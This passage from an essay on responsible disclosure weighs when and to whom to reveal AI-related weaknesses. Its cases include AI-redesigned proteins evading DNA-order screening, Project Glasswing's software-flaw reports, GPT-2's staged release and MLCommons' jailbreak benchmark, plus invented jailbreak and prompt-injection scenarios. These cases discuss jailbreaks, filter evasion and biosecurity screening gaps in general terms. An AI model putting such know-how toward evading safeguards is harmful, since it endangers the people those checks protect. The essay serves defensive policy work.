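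A developer could help schools detect chatbot-written work by invisibly marking its chatbot's text. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a method that was 99.9% effective on long enough passages. The method had been ready for about a year, but the company had spent about two years debating the project, partly because nearly a third of users surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if its text were marked. Even if OpenAI had released it, students could have avoided the mark by switching to a chatbot without one.

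The remaining option is to change the assessment. Schools can hold supervised exams, question students about their work, ask for drafts written in class, or set assignments that allow AI. The University of Sydney has allowed AI by default outside its supervised assessments since 2025, so that change took more than two years. Supervision needs rooms and staff, and a three-hour exam doesn't test whether a student can research a subject for a month. Of the cases here, coursework best fits Shevlane and Dafoe's argument, because the weak point was something schools valued.

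### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies that manufacture it. Many of these companies first use software to check each order for known dangerous sequences. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes manufacture as a key choke point because it turns a digital design into something physical.

According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the protein scientist David Baker worried that AI could redesign a dangerous protein so that DNA companies' screening software no longer recognised it. Before a workshop in October 2023, they sent altered sequences to four DNA companies, and virtually all passed the screening. A biosecurity official from the US National Security Council brought their paper to the workshop and told them that they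 probably shouldn't distribute it.

Wittmann and eleven co-authors used freely available design software to produce variants of proteins of concern, then checked whether the screening tools flagged them. Thousands got through, according to Microsoft's page on *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), the resulting paper in *Science*. The researchers first took the problem to the people who could fix it. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz says that four synthesis companies helped to test the tools and develop the patches. GlobalSpec reports that the patches updated the threat databases and adjusted the software, and that the tools then caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

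The team had described the effort publicly by December 2024, so the main work was done within about 14 months of the workshop. The *Science* paper appeared on 2 October 2025, after the companies had deployed the fix. The researchers left the sensitive data and code out of the paper and placed them under tiered access with IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit that checks who is requesting them.

Secrecy was also easier with so few suppliers. If each company has a 2% chance of leaking, as guessed earlier, the chance that at least one of the four leaks is about 8%. The laboratories that order DNA did not have to do anything, and most probably didn't notice the change.

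Shevlane and Dafoe used biology as an example of a field where publication helps defenders little, since some viruses have no vaccine. The DNA case doesn't contradict them, because the researchers disclosed a gap in a checkpoint rather than a way to make something dangerous. But it shows that defenders can sometimes keep dangerous knowledge from causing harm even where no cure exists.

The tools still missed 3% of the most dangerous sequences. All the sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows how well the proteins would work, and the test may overstate the danger. An outside scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that screening looks for known proteins of concern, and that predicting dangerous proteins nobody has made yet is a significant future challenge.

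The fix also does not cover anyone who avoids the participating companies. Some laboratories own machines that make DNA on site, with "no gatekeeper required", according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). James Diggans, one of the paper's co-authors, told AIChE that a 2023 US executive order encourages the makers of these machines to screen their customers. He may have meant President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

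### Project Glasswing

Software flaws should be the easy case, since defenders can change software more readily than anything else. In 2026 an AI developer gave selected defenders a head start, and its records show where the fixes slowed down.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company kept the model from the public and gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

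Anthropic published details only of flaws that already had patches. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a code computed from the details that reveals nothing about them but lets anyone check later that Anthropic has not changed its account.

Companies that owned their code moved quickly. In a 22 May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Other firms used a weaker, publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

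Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it reported to them. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of its open-source reports. The table compares its figures for November and 22 May. The May figures come from a message archived by Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists.

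| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about 3 patches a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog even if no new reports came in. The true backlog is smaller, because some maintainers ship fixes quietly and some of the 3,225 reports sent without an independent check are false alarms. But Anthropic has also confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

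### Doubts about the head start

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that almost nothing had been patched while Anthropic withheld the details. If he is right about other models, attackers could have found many of the same flaws already, and defenders' head start was worth less. Anthropic says that public models can find large numbers of flaws. Its claim for Mythos rests more on exploiting them, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides some outside support for this. It found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

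Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, checked the published records about five months into Anthropic's Glasswing project. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he reports finding 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger when its dashboard showed 421. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Inflated ratings waste maintainers' time because maintainers use severity to decide what to fix first. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other people were finding the same ones.

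### The load on maintainers and small organisations

The surge in reports of software flaws has reached projects with very few people. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, the team behind OpenSSL, the encryption program that had the Heartbleed flaw, said its security inbox went from receiving about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that efforts to find and disclose flaws are likely to fail if they ignore whether a project can respond.

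A patch then has to reach the organisations that run the software. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports an estimate by the security firm Tuskira that companies deploy a fix three to five months after someone privately reports the flaw. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours, so most of that time goes on writing the patch, publishing the advisory and testing. One flaw in ImageMagick, an image-processing program, can spread into 18 or more packages that reuse its code.

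Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* describes an estimate by IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat of the work required when everyone has to fix a flaw separately. For an imaginary flaw in a common Java component that affects 285,000 applications, each application would take 20 hours of engineering work and cost $2,500 to fix, for a total of 5.7 million hours. IBM and Red Hat sell help with such fixes, which may bias the estimate, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact hours. They also cite a study in which flaws in third-party components had a half-life of 358 days. By the formula in the section on slow fixes, that is an average exposure of about 516 days.

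Small organisations have the least access to the best tools. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project and predicted that hundreds of thousands would likely need advanced cyber tools. At that point, Glasswing covered at most about one in a thousand of them. Anthropic chose many of the new members because other organisations rely on their code, so a local clinic might benefit when its software supplier joined, without using the model itself.

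Anthropic has since widened access in other ways. In August it put the successor model into a product that scans a customer's code, as announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that customers receive findings and suggested patches but can't question the model directly, which makes it harder to misuse. On 6 October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a programme with three levels of access, and on 30 November it offered a newer version to verified US public-sector security teams.

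### Shared suppliers as a substitute for a central defender

Open-source software usually has no vendor a customer can call. Several companies now offer to take on that role, and TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* calls some of them maintainers of last resort. IBM and Red Hat's Project Lightwell writes patches for the exact versions its customers have pinned. Chainguard's Athena collects flaws its members have found with AI, patches them privately, and gives members the repaired software before anyone discloses the flaws. The Linux Foundation's Akrites offers maintainers a shared response team, and the US government has started a clearing house called Gold Eagle.

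Sharing patches privately protects members at some risk to everyone else. Athena claims more than two dozen members. If each of 24 members had a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 38%, and attackers would then know of the flaw before outsiders did. Membership also favours large banks and technology companies, although IBM offers part of Lightwell free to more than 185 research universities and 100 non-profits and think tanks.

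The four cases took very different amounts of time.

| Case | How defenders heard | Who had to act | What changed, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice checks | Press demonstrations and public warnings | Each bank | At least two banks still accepted a clone 21 months after the Lloyds demonstration |
| Coursework | The release of ChatGPT | Each school, often each teacher | A shared detector in 4 months; new assessment rules at Sydney after 2 years |
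| DNA orders | Private notice to suppliers | Four synthesis companies and their software providers | Updated screening within about 14 months |
| Software flaws | Private reports | Maintainers, then every organisation that runs the software | 12% of reported open-source flaws patched by November; an estimated 3 to 5 months for a fix to reach a firm |

The DNA fix was not especially fast by software standards, but it was nearly complete for those companies' customers on the day it took effect. The earlier formula for the last defender shows why the number of defenders matters. If each party takes 20 days on average, the last of 4 suppliers finishes after about 42 days and the last of 1,000 institutions after about 150, even if the institutions are as willing and able as the suppliers.

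Having few suppliers is not enough to ensure a good defense, since voice checks and plagiarism software also come from a small number of firms. The DNA companies had a fix that worked well, could install it without asking their customers, and, as far as anyone has reported, disrupted few legitimate orders. Turnitin could install its detector almost everywhere, but this spread the detector's mistakes just as widely. Nuance and its competitors could not offer banks a conclusive voice check.

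Regulators can also act as a central defender for the industries they supervise. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve reportedly summoned Wall Street's leaders to discuss it, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK banks*. Regulators can evidently warn the largest banks together in private. No comparable meeting about voice checks became public.

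### Whether only publication can warn scattered defenders

A researcher can call four DNA companies, but there are too many banks, schools and clinics to call each one. As Swire argued, publication may be the only way to warn them.

This reply is strongest for voice checks. Cloning services were already on sale, so criminals learned little from Cox's report, while customers learned that they might want to opt out of an optional check. In the earlier model, the extra misuse, v, was small. Suppose publicity raised misuse by a tenth and led banks to drop the check after 600 days instead of 700. Publishing would still be worth 700 − 1.1 × 600 = +40, although most of the harm would happen anyway. The question hardly arose for coursework, because students learned about the method from the product itself.

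The reply is weaker for DNA screening. Publishing the variants in 2023 would have warned every supplier, but it would also have given the variants to anyone who wanted to get past the checks, and the laboratories that read the paper could not have fixed anything. Publishing after the repair still reached suppliers outside the project, who could ask for the patches.

Software flaws fall in between. Anthropic could warn everyone that attackers would soon find flaws more easily, and tell them to install updates faster, without describing any particular flaw. That warning helps a hospital decide how often to update, but not which program to update most urgently. Naming the program before a patch exists would point attackers to it.

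A public warning also does little if each reader can postpone the decision. OpenAI told institutions to phase out voice checks but could not set a deadline. Bank supervisors can require banks to meet one, and they could allow banks time to set up another check for customers without smartphones.

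## Choosing what to publish, to whom and when

Researchers can't order a bank to meet a deadline, but they control what they publish, who sees it first and when. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing several ways of disclosing the same finding, because each helps attackers and defenders to a different degree.

### What a publisher can vary

Timing determines how long defenders can prepare before attackers learn of a method. Researchers can tell one company, several companies, a group of approved researchers or everybody. The detail they publish can range from a statement that a weakness exists to a tool that anyone can use. They can also release a defence with the attack, such as a filter or a safer procedure for staff.

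Leaving out code and tools makes a method harder to use for people with little skill, including defenders. The obstacle may not last, since a published result often leads others to build the missing tools.

In the earlier model, the level of detail affects both the extra misuse and how fast defenders act. Publishing full details was worth −600 for deployers on pinned versions, who took 180 days to switch. If the researcher instead named the affected versions but kept the method private, and misuse rose by only half, publishing would break even at a switching time of 200 days. Even if the vaguer warning slowed deployers a little, it would do much less harm than publishing full details.

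### The staged release of GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI tried to control when and to whom it released GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible text. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. In February it released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and called its plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

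The delay let OpenAI study each version before deciding on the next. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions. The 355-million version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model. It also said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. With the full model, it released a detector that recognised about 95% of the model's text, but it warned that the detector was not accurate enough to rely on alone.

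Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily copy the model and that withholding it was futile. In August, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, they published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who report software flaws often wait only about a month, while OpenAI had waited several.

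The copy proved that a delay could not keep the model from a capable team with access to that much computing, but not that an ordinary spammer could have built one. Once the students had published theirs, the spammer no longer needed to. OpenAI's finding of little misuse is also ambiguous, because it would be expected if the delay had worked or if the model had never been much use to criminals.

Staged release suits a new model better than a jailbreak, because a company can release a weaker model first and watch what people do with it. A researcher can't release a weaker version of a jailbreak, but they can describe it in general terms first and publish the method later.

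### Who must act, and can the researcher reach them?

A researcher who has tried an attack on only one model doesn't yet know who must act, because jailbreaks often work on other models too. They can test other companies' models before contacting anyone, but people often skip this step. According to *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk about reporting AI flaws, people who find a flaw tend to email a single company, post it on social media, or stay silent because they don't know where to report it.

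Private contact isn't always possible, since over a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had no reporting channel. The researcher can then look for someone else who can act or pass the report on, such as CERT/CC, a government testing institute or the cloud platform that sells access to the model. For an open-weight model, the nearest substitutes are the inference providers that run it. For a weakness in how institutions work, the substitute may be a regulator or a shared supplier.

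### Can they fix it before the embargo ends?

An embargo helps only those who can do something useful during it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined how existing disclosure policies would apply to typical flaws in machine learning. It found that patches often fix only part of the flaw and can be expensive or make the system work less well, and that some vendors can't or won't patch at all. CSET therefore recommends that disclosures emphasise mitigations, which reduce the harm while the flaw remains. For a prompt injection, the deployer might require the user's approval before an assistant sends email.

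The researcher can ask each defender how long it needs and choose a publication date by which the defenders whose systems account for most of the misuse can finish. Waiting for the slowest defender would leave everyone exposed for longer, and some defenders will never finish.

Some software developers reject embargoes for flaws found with AI, because others may already have found them the same way. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, would fix such a flaw in public as fast as possible if secrecy slows the work. This is a good argument for open-source software, where many people can help write the patch, but a weaker one for a hosted chatbot, which only the operator can change.

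The risk of a second discovery is still a reason to keep the embargo short. According to The Decoder, Himanshu Anand, the analyst who was the eleventh person to report one flaw, wants vendors to start the clock when a report arrives, not when staff later meet to assess it. A researcher can follow the same rule by counting the embargo from the day they sent the report.

### Who stays exposed afterwards?

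When the embargo ends, some people will still be using pinned versions, old devices or downloaded weights. Deployers who would switch if warned need to know which versions are affected. Extending the embargo doesn't protect the victims of someone who downloaded a model to get forbidden help.

However, a method usually loses value as other tools improve, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* points out that the method's score under the Frontier Model Forum's draft ratings can fall for the same reason. A researcher can therefore set a date to reconsider publication instead of promising permanent secrecy. If the method still works on the newest models at that point, it has kept its value and the researcher has a reason to wait longer.

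### Does the public need the details?

Defenders need different amounts of information. Customers need the product's name and an instruction to update it. A deployer may need a working example to test its own application, and a team that builds filters may need hundreds. Only customers need a public notice, and they need the least detail.

Canada's industry department (ISED) gives similar advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*. Evaluators should explain their purpose and methods, the systems they tested and the uncertainty in their results, but withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the evaluation.

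The case for publishing full details is stronger when many unknown defenders must test their own systems. Even then, a researcher may be able to offer a test without explaining the attack. In 2008, Dan Kaminsky put up a web page that tested for a DNS flaw he had not yet publicly explained. With a similar service for jailbreaks, it would be hard to keep the prompts secret, because anyone who used it to test a model they controlled could read them.

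The table sets out reasonable starting points for each group of defenders.

| Who must act | When to publish | Whom to tell first | What to make public | Defence to release alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator of a hosted model | After the fix, or by a fixed date | The operator | The problem and the dates; the method if new tests show that the fix holds | Usually none, since the operator makes the fix |
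| Several operators | On one date for all | Every affected operator at the same time | The affected models and the severity | Examples for training filters, shared privately |
| Downstream deployers | After the operator has added a filter | The operator and the cloud platforms | The affected versions and the mitigations | Test questions and safer settings |
| Hosts and holders of open weights | After the largest hosts have acted | Inference providers and model hubs | The affected models, but not the method | A filter that hosts can install |
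| Many institutions | At once if criminals already use the method, otherwise after a short preparation | Regulators and shared suppliers | Which check fails and what to use instead | A replacement procedure |

### How MLCommons released its jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, faced most of these choices when it released *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* in October 2026. It tested twelve known jailbreak techniques on eight open-weight models, using 264 harmful requests in eleven categories.

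MLCommons had already raised the general problem in a June post, *The patch model is breaking*, whose subtitle calls for a new way to disclose what AI evaluations find. The benchmark's makers cite the post in explaining that results meant to help developers can also show attackers which systems are vulnerable, which types of attack work and how models fail. They also distinguish a benchmark, which publicly compares many systems, from an ordinary flaw report, which describes one defect that a vendor might patch.

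They published the taxonomy of attacks, the scoring rules, the measured error rates of the automatic grader and an overall result for each named model. They withheld the attack prompts, reusable templates and code, and did not identify the techniques they had used. Authorised auditors and researchers can ask to see the evidence. They withheld the prompts partly to keep the scores accurate, because developers could train models on public prompts and raise their scores without making the models any safer.

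Because published results cannot be withdrawn, MLCommons judged each release decision by its worst realistic harm. For each category, it considered how severe and widespread the harm could be and whether attackers lacked information or materials. It reports results about weapons of mass harm only as averages across all eight models, and expects to continue doing so. Child-safety experts advised that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation. MLCommons plans to publish those results once it can calculate proper margins of error.

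Before the release, MLCommons sent preliminary results and its disclosure plan to members of its working group and to outside experts. A developer could have blocked publication only if its model's licence prohibited benchmarking, and none of the licences did. The consultation was not fully independent of the companies tested, because one of the paper's authors works at Google DeepMind and one of the eight models was Google's Gemma 4. But a company that could comment but not veto had less influence than one whose bounty contract forbids any disclosure.

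### The costs of withholding

Keeping an attack method secret can leave developers exposed if nobody tells them about it. A researcher can withhold the method from the public and still send it to every affected developer, but only if the researcher can reach them all and hasn't signed a non-disclosure agreement that forbids it. MLCommons would tell developers the general reason for a failure but keep the test prompts private. That makes sense for a benchmark, because a developer could otherwise train its model to pass the test. It would be a poor way to report a single jailbreak, because a developer needs the working example to check its fix.

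Withholding an attack also reduces pressure on companies that ignore reports. A researcher can still apply pressure by publishing the date of the report, its severity and the company's response, without the method. The price that FAR.AI calculated for breaking each model, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, can also embarrass a company without giving anyone a prompt. A company can deny a claim that outsiders can't test, so the researcher needs someone independent to reproduce the result. Even then, a company whose customers don't care may do nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave nevertheless consider it unsafe to publish a powerful jailbreak openly before a fix.

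Results that nobody can check are a more serious problem for science. JailbreakBench, another benchmark, requires researchers to submit their attack prompts openly so that others can repeat the tests. MLCommons says that it keeps the full records for authorised reviewers, and suggests that researchers deposit findings with a time stamp to preserve their credit. So far it has mentioned only one such review, in which a member organisation examined the attack code.

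One of MLCommons's own figures shows why outside checks matter. The automatic grader wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers in the sample that people had checked. At that error rate, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give unsafe answers 37.9% of the time, yet the average reported rate under attack was 18.65%. MLCommons warns readers not to treat the rates as precise. The sample was probably harder to grade than the rest, but outsiders can't confirm this without seeing the answers.

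The last drawback is that people with access gain an advantage over everyone else. OpenUK, which represents the UK's open technology sector, warns that the security of open-source software will increasingly depend on "commercial subscriptions and membership schemes". At Chainguard's Athena, for instance, members who submit a flaw choose who else may see it and how long the embargo lasts, so a hospital outside the scheme may learn of the flaw later.

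Restricted access can still be fair if it goes to those who can protect other people and ends on a known date. The largest version of Grover, a fake-news generator, went first to researchers who emailed to ask for it, then to everyone several months later. IBBIS checks requests for the sensitive DNA-screening data. Both approaches still give an advantage to the people who get access, and whoever approves requests may favour famous institutions. But a maintainer who publishes a patch for everyone on the day members of a restricted group receive it removes most of the harm to outsiders.

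### A jailbreak of one hosted model

The next three findings are invented. In the first, a researcher finds a universal jailbreak for a company's chatbot. The jailbreak fails on four competing models, so only one company has to act. The company has a reporting channel and says it can add a filter within a week. The researcher agrees to wait 30 days and makes sure the terms allow them to publish afterwards.

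When the filter is ready, the researcher tests it with the original prompt and with reworded versions. Suppose the attack's success rate has fallen from 90% to 20%. The filter blocks about 78% of the attempts that used to work, which is less than the roughly 89% needed for publishing to break even in the earlier illustration, so the researcher should keep the method private and ask for a better filter. If a second version cuts the success rate to 3%, it blocks about 97%, and publishing the method becomes much easier to justify.

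The researcher should also test the pinned versions of the model, since the filter may not cover them. The chatbot's users have nothing to install, so the public doesn't need the prompt in order to act. The prompt is mainly useful to other developers and researchers, who can study why it worked. If the company never replies, the researcher can publish the dates and severity after 30 days, and privately offer the method to a government testing institute that could press the company to act.

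### A jailbreak that also works on open weights

In the second finding, a jailbreak works on hosted models from three companies and on two popular open-weight models. The researcher tells the three companies on the same day. The researcher also contacts the largest inference providers that run the open-weight models and gives them a filter to install. Leaving out the many small providers keeps the risk of a leak low.

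The filter carries some risk of its own, because an attacker who obtains it can keep changing a prompt until the filter lets it through. The researcher might first send the filter to the providers privately, and publish it only if the smaller hosts have no other protection.

A longer embargo would not stop people with private copies of the weights from using the jailbreak, so the public notice should name the affected models and leave out the prompt. The notice may be the only warning for a small host that nobody has contacted.

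In the earlier calculation for open weights, hosts had to end more than 82% of the misuse for publishing the full method to do net good. If a notice without the prompt raises misuse by only half, and hosts still act within 10 days, the threshold falls to about 34%. The lower threshold assumes that hosts can act without seeing the prompt, which is why offering the filter is useful.

The choice would be different for a prompt injection that affected the same models. Most people who run an assistant on their own copy of a model would want to protect it. They would need to know how the attack reaches the assistant and which permissions to remove, so a more detailed notice could help far more defenders.

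### A fraud method against small banks

In the third finding, a researcher discovers that freely available AI tools can defeat the check that about 900 small banks use before restoring a customer's account access. Because criminals can switch between tools, each bank has to change its own procedure.

Since the researcher can't expect 900 banks to keep a secret, they can contact the banking regulator, the banks' trade association and the few companies that supply the checking software. These organisations can confirm the problem, ask whether any bank has already lost money this way and prepare a replacement check, such as calling the customer back on a number already on file.

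If criminals already use the method, the warning should go out immediately, because they will learn little from it and the banks may not know what is happening. If nobody seems to be using it, it is worth waiting a few weeks so that suppliers can change the default settings and the regulator can set a date by which banks must stop relying on the check.

The banks need to know which check fails, although telling them also gives criminals a hint. The banks don't need the names of the AI tools or the steps of the fraud. Customers should also be told which check fails, so that they can ask their bank to add a second one. If the regulator has done nothing by the end of the preparation period, the researcher should publish the same warning anyway, since any bank can start making those calls the next morning.
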